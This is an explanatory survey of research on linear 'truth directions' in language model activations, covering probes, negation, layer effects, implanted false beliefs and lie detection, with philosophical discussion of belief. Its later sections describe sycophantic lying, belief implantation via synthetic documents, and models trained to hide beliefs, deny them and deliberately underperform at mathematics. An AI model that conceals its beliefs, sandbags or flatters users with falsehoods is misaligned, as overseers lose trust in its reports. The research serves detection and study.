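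Bürger and colleagues tested this account mainly on Llama-3-8B, using statements on six topics and a negated version of each statement. The general direction separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, on topics they had left out when fitting it. The polarity-sensitive direction misclassified nearly every negated statement, as the account predicts. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B.

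Their classifier was right on 94 percent of simple statements about new topics, no better than logistic regression fitted to the same mixture. It did better than logistic regression on less familiar material, with 75 percent accuracy against 70 on sentences that joined two claims with "and" or "or". On lies and honest replies that the model produced in role-played scenes, it was 95 percent accurate against 79 for logistic regression, although that test had only 104 replies. After removing both directions, they could still separate true from false statements about cities, so the activations contained further information about truth that was tied to that topic.

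### The verdict changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues analyzed layer 12 of 32, where true and false statements were furthest apart. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B.

A probe fitted to affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On the negated versions, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it scored the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. By the middle layers it ranked them correctly. We would expect this from the worked example if the weights shift with depth, and they do. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation connected with truth, and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12 each accounted for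 about 33 percent, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-sensitive one.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that Bürger and colleagues had measured the model partway through its processing, and that the two-dimensional picture is not a universal property of truth directions. They also describe what the early probes detect as a surface feature, but it seems to be more than that, because the early layers separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan", which have the same form. It seems more likely that the model first represents whether the city and the country go together, and only later processes the "not" in negated statements.

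Difficulty matters too. Poulis and colleagues compared three groups of statements:

- facts to look up, such as where one city is, or two cities joined by "and"
- counts, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list
- sums with one, two or three operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48

For the first group, truth was easy to read in early to middle layers. For sums, it emerged much later, and it never became very clear when there was more than one operation. The model did well at counting with lists of two cities, perhaps because "exactly 2 of 2" only requires checking that both cities are in the country, but it went wrong once the list had three. On lists of five, a probe fitted to lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57, while a probe fitted to lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore still carried some information about whether the harder statements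 were true, but along a different direction.

It is hard to know how much of this is about truth, because a small model that has to count cities in a single pass may not have the right answer, and then no probe could find it. Poulis and colleagues didn't check how often the models' own answers about the statements were correct. All four models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps.

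They also varied the instructions, giving the statement alone in one version and placing it between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:" in another. The truth directions for simple facts in these two versions were almost at right angles, while different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Adding the question also helped some probes transfer. At layer 25, a probe fitted to sums with one operation averaged 0.96 on simple facts without the question and 1.0 with it. A probe fitted to two-operation sums transferred weakly without the question but reached 0.96 with it.

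A control experiment by Poulis and colleagues suggests why. When they kept the question but left out the word "Answer", the direction was again close to the one for bare statements. With "Answer" at the end, the model's next token is its reply, so a probe there may partly be detecting the "yes" or "no" the model is about to produce. That reply has the same form whether the statement is about cities or sums, which would explain why the direction transfers better.

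### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

By 2025, researchers disagreed about whether there was one truth direction or many. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets at once and concluded in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* that a universal boundary between true and false might exist. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that probes trained to detect a model's errors on one task worked on another only if the two tasks needed similar skills.

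Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both can be right, because a model can have general and specialized truth directions at the same time. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth:

- definitional: "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
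- fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical: judging whether an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, is wrong

Probes fitted to any one kind of truth worked well on the others. For example, a probe fitted to definitional truths had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truths. Frodo is fictional, so a direction that separates true from false statements about both Frodo and boiling water can't depend only on physical facts. It could depend on whether a statement fits the relevant texts.

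Ying and colleagues then added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a multiple-choice science question and noted its answer. They then repeated the question, adding an invented biography of the user, such as a mathematician with a PhD from Berkeley, and saying that the user favored a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. The comparison cases used the same biography and question, but the user favored the model's original answer and the model kept it. For what they call expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as the lie.

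The probes for the five kinds of truth almost completely failed on both, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The result is strange for the inverted set because true statements count as lies there, so a probe that still tracked plain truth would have scored close to 0, and one that tracked honesty in this inverted sense would have scored close to 1.

The model may not have been lying in the sycophancy result. Ying and colleagues treat its first answer as its real belief, but a person who hears that a Berkeley mathematician disagrees may sincerely change her mind. If the model did something similar, a truth probe should not flag its second answer. The model switched less often when it had been confident, which fits this reading. It switched in only 8.5 percent of cases overall.

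### One direction that covers everything

Ying and colleagues fitted a single probe to all the sets together, and it did well on every set, about as well as the best specialized probes. They conclude that general truth directions exist, even though fitting a probe to one set often fails to find them.

A direction that separates true from false statements in several datasets may not correspond to a single feature of the model. Suppose that factual statements lie at (1, 0) if true and (−1, 0) if false, while answers in the sycophancy set lie at (0, 1) if honest and (0, −1) if not. A direction fitted to the factual statements, (1, 0), gives every answer in the sycophancy set a score of zero. The direction (1, 1) gives every true or honest item a score of 1 and every false or dishonest item a score of −1. It separates both sets perfectly, even though the model in this example has two unrelated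 features and no general one. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

They also found directions specialized to single sets. They first fitted a probe to all the sets, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until they had five general directions. The first correctly classified 85 percent of logical statements and every example of a model lying about insider trading. After also removing directions that only some of the sets shared, they fitted a probe to each set separately. Each probe did well on its own set but hardly better than chance on the others.

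How well a probe transferred could be predicted almost perfectly from the angle between directions, with an *R*² of 0.98, once Ying and colleagues had changed how they measured the angle. The ordinary cosine managed only 0.56. Llama's activations have 8,192 entries, but nearly all of their variation lies along fewer than 100 directions, and the cosine gives the rest just as much weight. Their version weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

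cos_Σ(*v*, *w*) = (*v* · Σ*w*) / √((*v* · Σ*v*)(*w* · Σ*w*))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Take the directions (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 25) / 26 = −0.92, so they seem nearly opposite. If the activations have a variance of 1 in the first entry and only 0.01 in the second, the weighted cosine is (1 − 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.6. The two directions then rank most statements in a similar way. This is a reason for caution about the right angles that Poulis and colleagues found between prompts, because they used the ordinary cosine. Their transfer tests, which don't depend on angles, are better evidence.

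Post-training seems to separate sycophancy from other falsehoods. Probes fitted to the other kinds of truth, except ethics, detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama's 70- and 8-billion-parameter models, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do. The two changes occur together, but the experiment doesn't show that one causes the other.

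The general direction had little influence on what the model said. Ying and colleagues took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then pushed the activations of Llama's 8-billion-parameter model along each direction and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The specialized directions raised this by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5 percent more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, and the direction for sycophancy alone lowered it even more. Ying and colleagues think the general direction lowered it because that direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which is irrelevant to these questions.

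These effects are far smaller than those in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, which used different models, directions and a different task. Their prompt asked the model to label a statement as true or false, which requires a stored verdict. A model can say who wrote a book by retrieving the name, without judging any statement. The truth direction may therefore meet the use condition for representation when a model assesses claims, but not when it answers a question directly.

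### Why text prediction would produce a truth direction

Next-token training penalizes errors the same way on true and false text, so it isn't obvious why a network would learn to represent whether a statement is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this happens because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

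Their evidence from real text is modest. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators marked about 2 percent of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the annotators labeled events rather than sentences. In "The minister did not resign", the resignation is a false event, though the sentence may be true. The figures show that events that didn't happen cluster in certain articles, which only indirectly supports the claim about false statements.

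The rest of the case comes from an artificial world. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are 100 possible attributes. A model that ignores the first pair should always give "British" a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/100, or about 80 percent. A model that checks the first pair should give "British" nearly 100 percent after "Paris" and only 1 percent after "Rome". Checking the first pair reduces prediction loss most when ρ is 0.5, by a full bit per text if there are very many attributes. When ρ is 0.99, the reduction is only 0.08 bits.

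Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer separates true from false statements. The layer first memorizes which attribute goes with which subject. It also learns to subtract a vector for the given subject and add a vector for the subject that the attribute belongs to. If "Paris" follows "France's capital", the two vectors cancel, but if "Rome" follows, the result is the Italy vector minus the France vector.

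In a simplified version, suppose the first two entries of an activation represent France and Italy, and the third represents the model's prediction, "British", with strength 1. A correct country-capital pair gives (0, 0, 1). Giving France's capital as Rome produces (−1, 1, 1), and giving Italy's capital as Paris produces (1, −1, 1). No linear probe could separate true from false at this point, because the true activation lies halfway between the two false ones.

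The network then normalizes each activation by dividing it by its length. The true one has length 1, so it stays the same. The false ones have length √3, or about 1.73, so their third entry shrinks from 1 to 0.58. This gives "British" a lower score after a falsehood, which makes the model less confident and lowers its penalty in this world. It also lets a linear probe tell true pairs from false ones, because the third entry is now 1 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the linear separation in their model depends on normalization.

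They also trained such networks from scratch, with ρ at 0.99. The networks memorized nearly all the correct pairs within about 1,000 batches of training text. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, at about the time the networks became less confident after false pairs. Small transformers trained on real facts in English, again in pairs that were both true or both false, went through the same two phases.

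An older explanation is that models learn to recognize types of writer, for example from the formal style of an encyclopedia. The artificial texts have no style, so the experiment shows that a truth direction can arise without such clues. It doesn't show that truth directions in large models arise the same way, and Ravfogel and colleagues present their explanation as one possible route. In the English experiments, each network learned only one type of fact, such as where people work. The theory therefore doesn't yet explain why, in large models, a truth direction fitted to statements about numbers also works for statements about Spanish words.

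A test on Llama-3-8B fits the theory better. The model completed a statement about which language someone speaks, and the probability of the correct language was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Pushing the activations toward the average for true statements tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. This effect is much larger than the one Ying and colleagues measured, perhaps because the false sentences had made another falsehood more likely to follow.

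In the artificial world, a statement counts as "true" if it gives a subject the attribute that usually appears with it, so a falsehood that most of the training texts repeated would be grouped with the true statements.

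## Whether truth directions follow the facts, the training text or the speaker being played

If a truth direction can arise from what training texts usually repeat, the directions in real language models may follow the texts rather than the facts. Such directions would still score well, because researchers mostly test them on claims where the facts, the texts and popular opinion agree. To find out which of these a direction follows, researchers have to test it on claims where they disagree.

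### Tracking a fact and agreeing with it

In 1981, the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge is true belief that tracks the fact. This means the person would not have believed it if it had been false, and would still have believed it if it had been true in slightly different circumstances. We can apply the main part of this test to any internal state by asking whether the state would have been different if the fact had been different.

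A probe's AUROC measures whether it agrees with a list of sentences labeled true or false, which is much less demanding than following the facts. Even a stuck thermometer is right as long as the temperature doesn't change. When a researcher replaces "Toronto" with "Chicago" in "The city of Toronto is in Canada", the sentence becomes false, but the facts stay the same. A good score shows that the model distinguishes the two sentences, but not what its activations would have been if Chicago had been in Canada.

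For a model trained only on text, any dependence on the facts runs through what people wrote. If *F* is the fact, *T* is the whole training text and *h* is an activation, then

I(*F*; *h*) ≤ I(*F*; *T*)

where I is the information that one carries about the other, across the ways the world might have been. Unless the prompt adds something, the activation can't carry more information about the fact than the training text does.

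A model may track some facts and not others. If France had a different capital, nearly every text about France would be different, and so would a model trained on them. If goldfish really forgot everything after three seconds, biologists would have written different papers, but popular articles would be much the same, so a model that follows those articles doesn't track how long goldfish remember things.

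### Knowledge from other people's words

A model that depends on text can still represent the world, because people depend on text too. Philosophers use "testimony" for what we learn from what others say or write, such as, for most of us, the date of Napoleon's death. An encyclopedia's reader tracks that date if its writers would have printed a different date had he died in a different year. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a state can represent something that never acts on it directly. For example, a barometer's reading is about a coming storm, although the storm doesn't cause the reading. A drop in air pressure causes both.

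Testimony can also fail to track the facts. In one of Nozick's examples, a grandmother knows her grandson is well when he visits because she can see him. But if he were ill, her family would still tell her he was well, so their reports alone would not track his health, even if every report were true.

A person can also distrust testimony. Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs independent reasons to believe a speaker, but hardly anyone thinks she should keep believing one who says he is lying. Experiments can test whether training on text allows this kind of distrust.

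### Forty thousand documents about something false

Researchers can change what a model reads about the world while the facts stay the same. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, chose 24 false claims and, for each one, described a world in which it was true. A language model wrote 40,000 documents set in each world, including textbooks, news articles and academic papers. The researchers mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, one claim at a time.

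The trained models applied most of the claims in tasks that involved them only indirectly. The tests for the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's equipment budget. The models also maintained most claims through a four-turn debate with another language model that pointed out contradictions.

Slocum and colleagues then trained truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the false claims and their correct alternatives. They counted a claim as implanted only if the probe classified it as true and the correct alternative as false.

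They also ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims, added 20 claims they had not implanted, and looked for any direction that separated true from false across all of them. Each probe learned from 59 of the 60 topics and had to classify the remaining one. They included the implanted true claims so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which topics came from artificial documents.

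| Kind of false claim | Example | Ordinary truth probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly fooled | Missed all of them |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly fooled | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly fooled | Detected them |
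| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not fooled | Detected them |

The ordinary probes' classifications changed when the text changed, even though the facts about Roman concrete and Johnson's career stayed the same. So for plausible claims, the truth direction follows the text when the text and the facts disagree.

The stricter probes' success is harder to interpret. The researchers found that one of these probes responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and partly to how normal a text seemed. The artificial documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have relied on them. Its success therefore doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims.

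What the models accepted depended on their earlier training as well as on what they had read most recently. The probability that the original model gave to a false answer predicted well how strongly the claim took hold, with an *r*² of about 0.6 on most measures. The false inverse cube law conflicts with a vast amount of physics in the original training text, and that conflict probably protected the model, though only partly. The model trained on this law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it.

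### Documents labeled as false

In another version, every document began with a notice that it was fake and was meant to make a language model believe something false. Some notices also listed the false parts. The notices weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones. Yet a model easily recognized such documents as untrustworthy when Slocum and colleagues asked it about them directly.

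Training also instilled the claims about equally well whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. This is the clearest difference from how people respond to testimony, since a person who read the same warning 40,000 times would presumably not end up believing the claim.

The model didn't come to believe the claim when it was trained on conversations that included an instruction to pretend the claim was true. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the model answered normally again. They suspect that this training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers, but they didn't test that mechanism directly.

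Models do weigh the sources of claims in a prompt. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked them the related question. They copied activations from the model's reasoning into a neutral prompt and scored the resulting text by how often it mentioned the true answer minus how often it mentioned the false one, both as shares. Llama-3 70B had a median score of 0.61 with no false claim, 0.27 when the prompt attributed the claim to an anonymous Reddit post, and 0.20 when it attributed it to Encyclopedia Britannica. For Gemma-3 27B, the scores were 0.45, −0.22 and −0.40. So these models can discount a weak source when answering a question, although the labeled documents show that models don't reliably do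 the same when trained on a text.

### What the surrounding text does to a probe

Slocum and colleagues also tried to implant the claims without training, by putting persuasive instructions before the conversation (a system prompt). The ordinary truth probes again classified most of the false claims as true, although the model often abandoned them when challenged. A probe's output can therefore depend on the current prompt as well as on the training text.

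It is reasonable for a probe's truth score to depend partly on the prompt. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of sentences about a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". Anyone who accepts the first sentence should find the second more likely. Probes of Llama-2 and OLMo models generally responded to such information, but unrelated sentences often changed their scores too. Moving the first sentence's activation along the truth direction also appeared to affect the second sentence's position along it, which is evidence that models use the direction when drawing inferences from a text.

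### A flat-earther answers a question

When a model plays a character, what the character would claim can differ from what the model would normally answer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models. The models gave half of the answers as an ordinary assistant and half while playing one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The researchers tested whether a probe would score the assistant's true answers above the characters' false ones.

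If each answer comes after the prompt that produced it, a probe can succeed just by detecting role-play. So in a second test, the researchers placed both answers after the role-play prompt. A third test separated truth from obedience. For example, after an instruction to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the researchers compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama.

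| What the researchers fitted the probe to | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the role-play prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements on their own | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as an assistant's replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
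| Statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the second test, two of these probes scored the character's falsehood above the truth more than half the time. Seven of the eight older probes in the study scored somewhat or far below chance on the obedience test, and the eighth gave reversed scores elsewhere. They had apparently learned to detect obedience, which usually goes with truth in an assistant.

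The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training questions came with instructions to answer incorrectly, so the true answer was no longer the obedient or the most likely one. The researchers designed the probe for the obedience test, so its perfect score there is weaker evidence than its scores on the two role-play tests, which were 0.90 or above on all three models. A model playing a flat-earther evidently still contains the information needed to distinguish its usual answer from the character's.

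Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so its usual answer was always correct in this study. The probe may therefore follow either the facts or the assistant's usual answer.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) measures how far role-play moves the truth scores of statements that a historical figure believed. Ordinary false statements score 0 on average, and true ones score 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the scores of false beliefs from the character's era by only 0.05. A more thorough form of character training raised them by 0.12, and the model then defended those beliefs 62 percent of the time when challenged.

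Training that made the model broadly malicious had a larger effect, raising falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28. So whether the truth direction moves depends on how a model comes to make false claims. The small shifts under role-play seem to conflict with the persuasive prompts that caused errors in Slocum and colleagues' probes. But those prompts stated a claim as fact, whereas a role-play prompt describes someone who believes it.

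### Models with something to hide

A probe meant to reveal what a model believes should still work when the model has been trained to conceal its beliefs. Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute tested this in *Did you lie?* (2026). They first examined seven families of existing test models and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they claimed. A model that has learned to answer "green" when asked the color of the sky may have no contrary belief for a probe to find.

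They therefore trained 13 versions of two Qwen models that reasoned openly about a hidden belief but denied it in their answers. One version, which treated the user as female, translated "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine "allée" but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The beliefs carried over to new tasks to varying degrees. The Qwen 3.6 versions relied on the trained gender in 78 percent of new cases where it mattered, and models that deliberately underperformed at mathematics reasoned about doing so in 94 percent.

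The table compares these models with models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies identified as lies and the share of honest answers identified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, hidden beliefs | AUROC, hidden beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted to honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
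| Probe that reads the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

By AUROC, the probes still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, so part of the failure came from the cutoff between the two. When a model got the gender secret from a prompt instead of training, the probe based on instructions still did poorly, so it wasn't suited to this kind of lie. But the follow-up probe scored 0.85 in that case, which suggests that training had weakened that probe's signal.

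Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Their results also concern honesty more than fact, because the model had no evidence about the user's gender and so its hidden belief couldn't track anything about the user.

### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. All four come in degrees:

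- **Accuracy:** the state should usually be right about matters on which we expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence:** verdicts should fit together. If "the cup is to the right of the dog" counts as true, so should "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the method should also work on sentences joined by "and" or "or".
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and other subjects.
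- **Use:** the model should rely on the state to decide what to output.

The evidence on truth directions meets them unevenly.

| Standard | Evidence in favor | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes classify uncontroversial statements well, even on new topics | Most people also believe those true statements |
| Coherence | Probes fitted to both affirmative and negated sentences can handle "not" | Unrelated sentences can change the scores |
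| Uniformity | One direction can cover several kinds of truth, and one probe worked across 15 characters | Many probes fail on role-play, flattery or hidden beliefs |
| Use | Moving a statement along the direction can change the model's verdict on it | A similar change barely affects answers to factual questions |

On coherence, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes fitted to simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on statements joined by "and", but less well on those joined by "or". Accuracy has the strongest support, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that it is weak evidence of belief on its own, because usable tests rely on settled facts that most people also accept.

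The evidence that models use their beliefs looks stronger under a different definition of belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a state that guides the response, whether or not the model holds it true. They steered the final answer in 67 to 85 percent of cases by amplifying one of two competing answers in the activations. But a state that represents New York can guide an answer without marking any claim about New York as true.

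### Whether to call them beliefs

The best argument for attributing beliefs to a model is that doing so predicts what the model will do. Slocum and colleagues' models learned false claims from English documents. They then gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and relied on the claims when writing code and making estimates. Saying that a model believes cakes bake at 450°F explains all of this more simply than assuming a separate habit for each task. Herrmann and Levinstein also argue that a system can track truth as a means to another goal, such as predicting text.

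The case against attributing beliefs to a model is that its apparent beliefs change easily. If a model uses the inverse cube law in one task and rejects it in another, it is unclear what it believes about gravity. Von Klinski and colleagues deal with role-play by stipulating that the ordinary assistant's answers are the model's beliefs. This is sensible for detecting lies, but it doesn't show that the model is speaking as itself when it answers as the assistant and only pretending when it plays a flat-earther.

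Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have beliefs. Most theories of belief require stable dispositions to act as well as representations, and it is unclear whether a model's outputs are stable enough. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that there may be no fact of the matter about how a concept made for people applies to systems so different from people.

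The word "belief" seems most justified when a model relies on a claim across many tasks and keeps asserting it when challenged, as with the plausible implanted falsehoods. Those falsehoods also show that belief has to be kept separate from truth-tracking, because a model can believe a claim in this sense without tracking whether it is true.

### Where the training text is wrong

Common misconceptions are a natural test because truth and popular opinion differ on them. *HalluLens* (2025) describes the best-known collection, TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, mostly about false beliefs that appear often in training data. But the benchmark scores a model's answers, and a correct answer doesn't show what the activations represent or where the correction came from, since the training text also contains articles that debunk popular myths.

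A more direct test would be to fit a truth probe to uncontroversial statements and then apply it to misconceptions. If the probe classified "A goldfish's memory lasts three seconds" as true, it would be following popular opinion. If it classified the sentence as false, it would not be following popular opinion in that case, but it might still be following what experts have written.

Sturgeon and colleagues' historical claims come close to such a test. After the model was trained in character, the false beliefs of past eras had an average truth score of 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims that were accepted then and still are. The training had raised the false beliefs' average by only 0.05, so it apparently started at about 0.38, far above the scores of ordinary falsehoods. This might be because centuries of text treated these beliefs as true, or because they are harder to classify than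 the simple statements that set the scale. The model's scores from before this training, for falsehoods that are on the same topics but that nobody in that era believed, would help decide between these explanations.

A model that corrected an error repeated throughout its training text would be stronger evidence that truth directions follow the facts. Even a text-only model could do this, because it can learn from what the text implies as well as what it states. Suppose thousands of documents give an invented town's population as 50,000 but also report school enrollments, water use and election results that fit a population of 200,000. Researchers could train one model on these documents and another on documents with the same stated population but records that fit 50,000. If a truth probe favored 200,000 only in the first model, the activations would be following evidence about the town rather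 than the repeated claim.

Goldstein and Levinstein think a capable model could plausibly form hypotheses about the world that produced its text, though they admit that direct evidence is limited. They cite Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on the outputs of a hidden process and found that the arrangement of the networks' activations matched what an ideal reasoner would believe about the process. Inferring that process is much simpler than finding a false population figure in a library.

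A model could go beyond its training text altogether only if it had another source of information, such as post-training that rewards code for passing tests. If most of the training text recommended a command that no longer worked, the model could learn from failed tests to stop using it. Researchers could then check whether a truth probe had also stopped classifying "This command works" as true.
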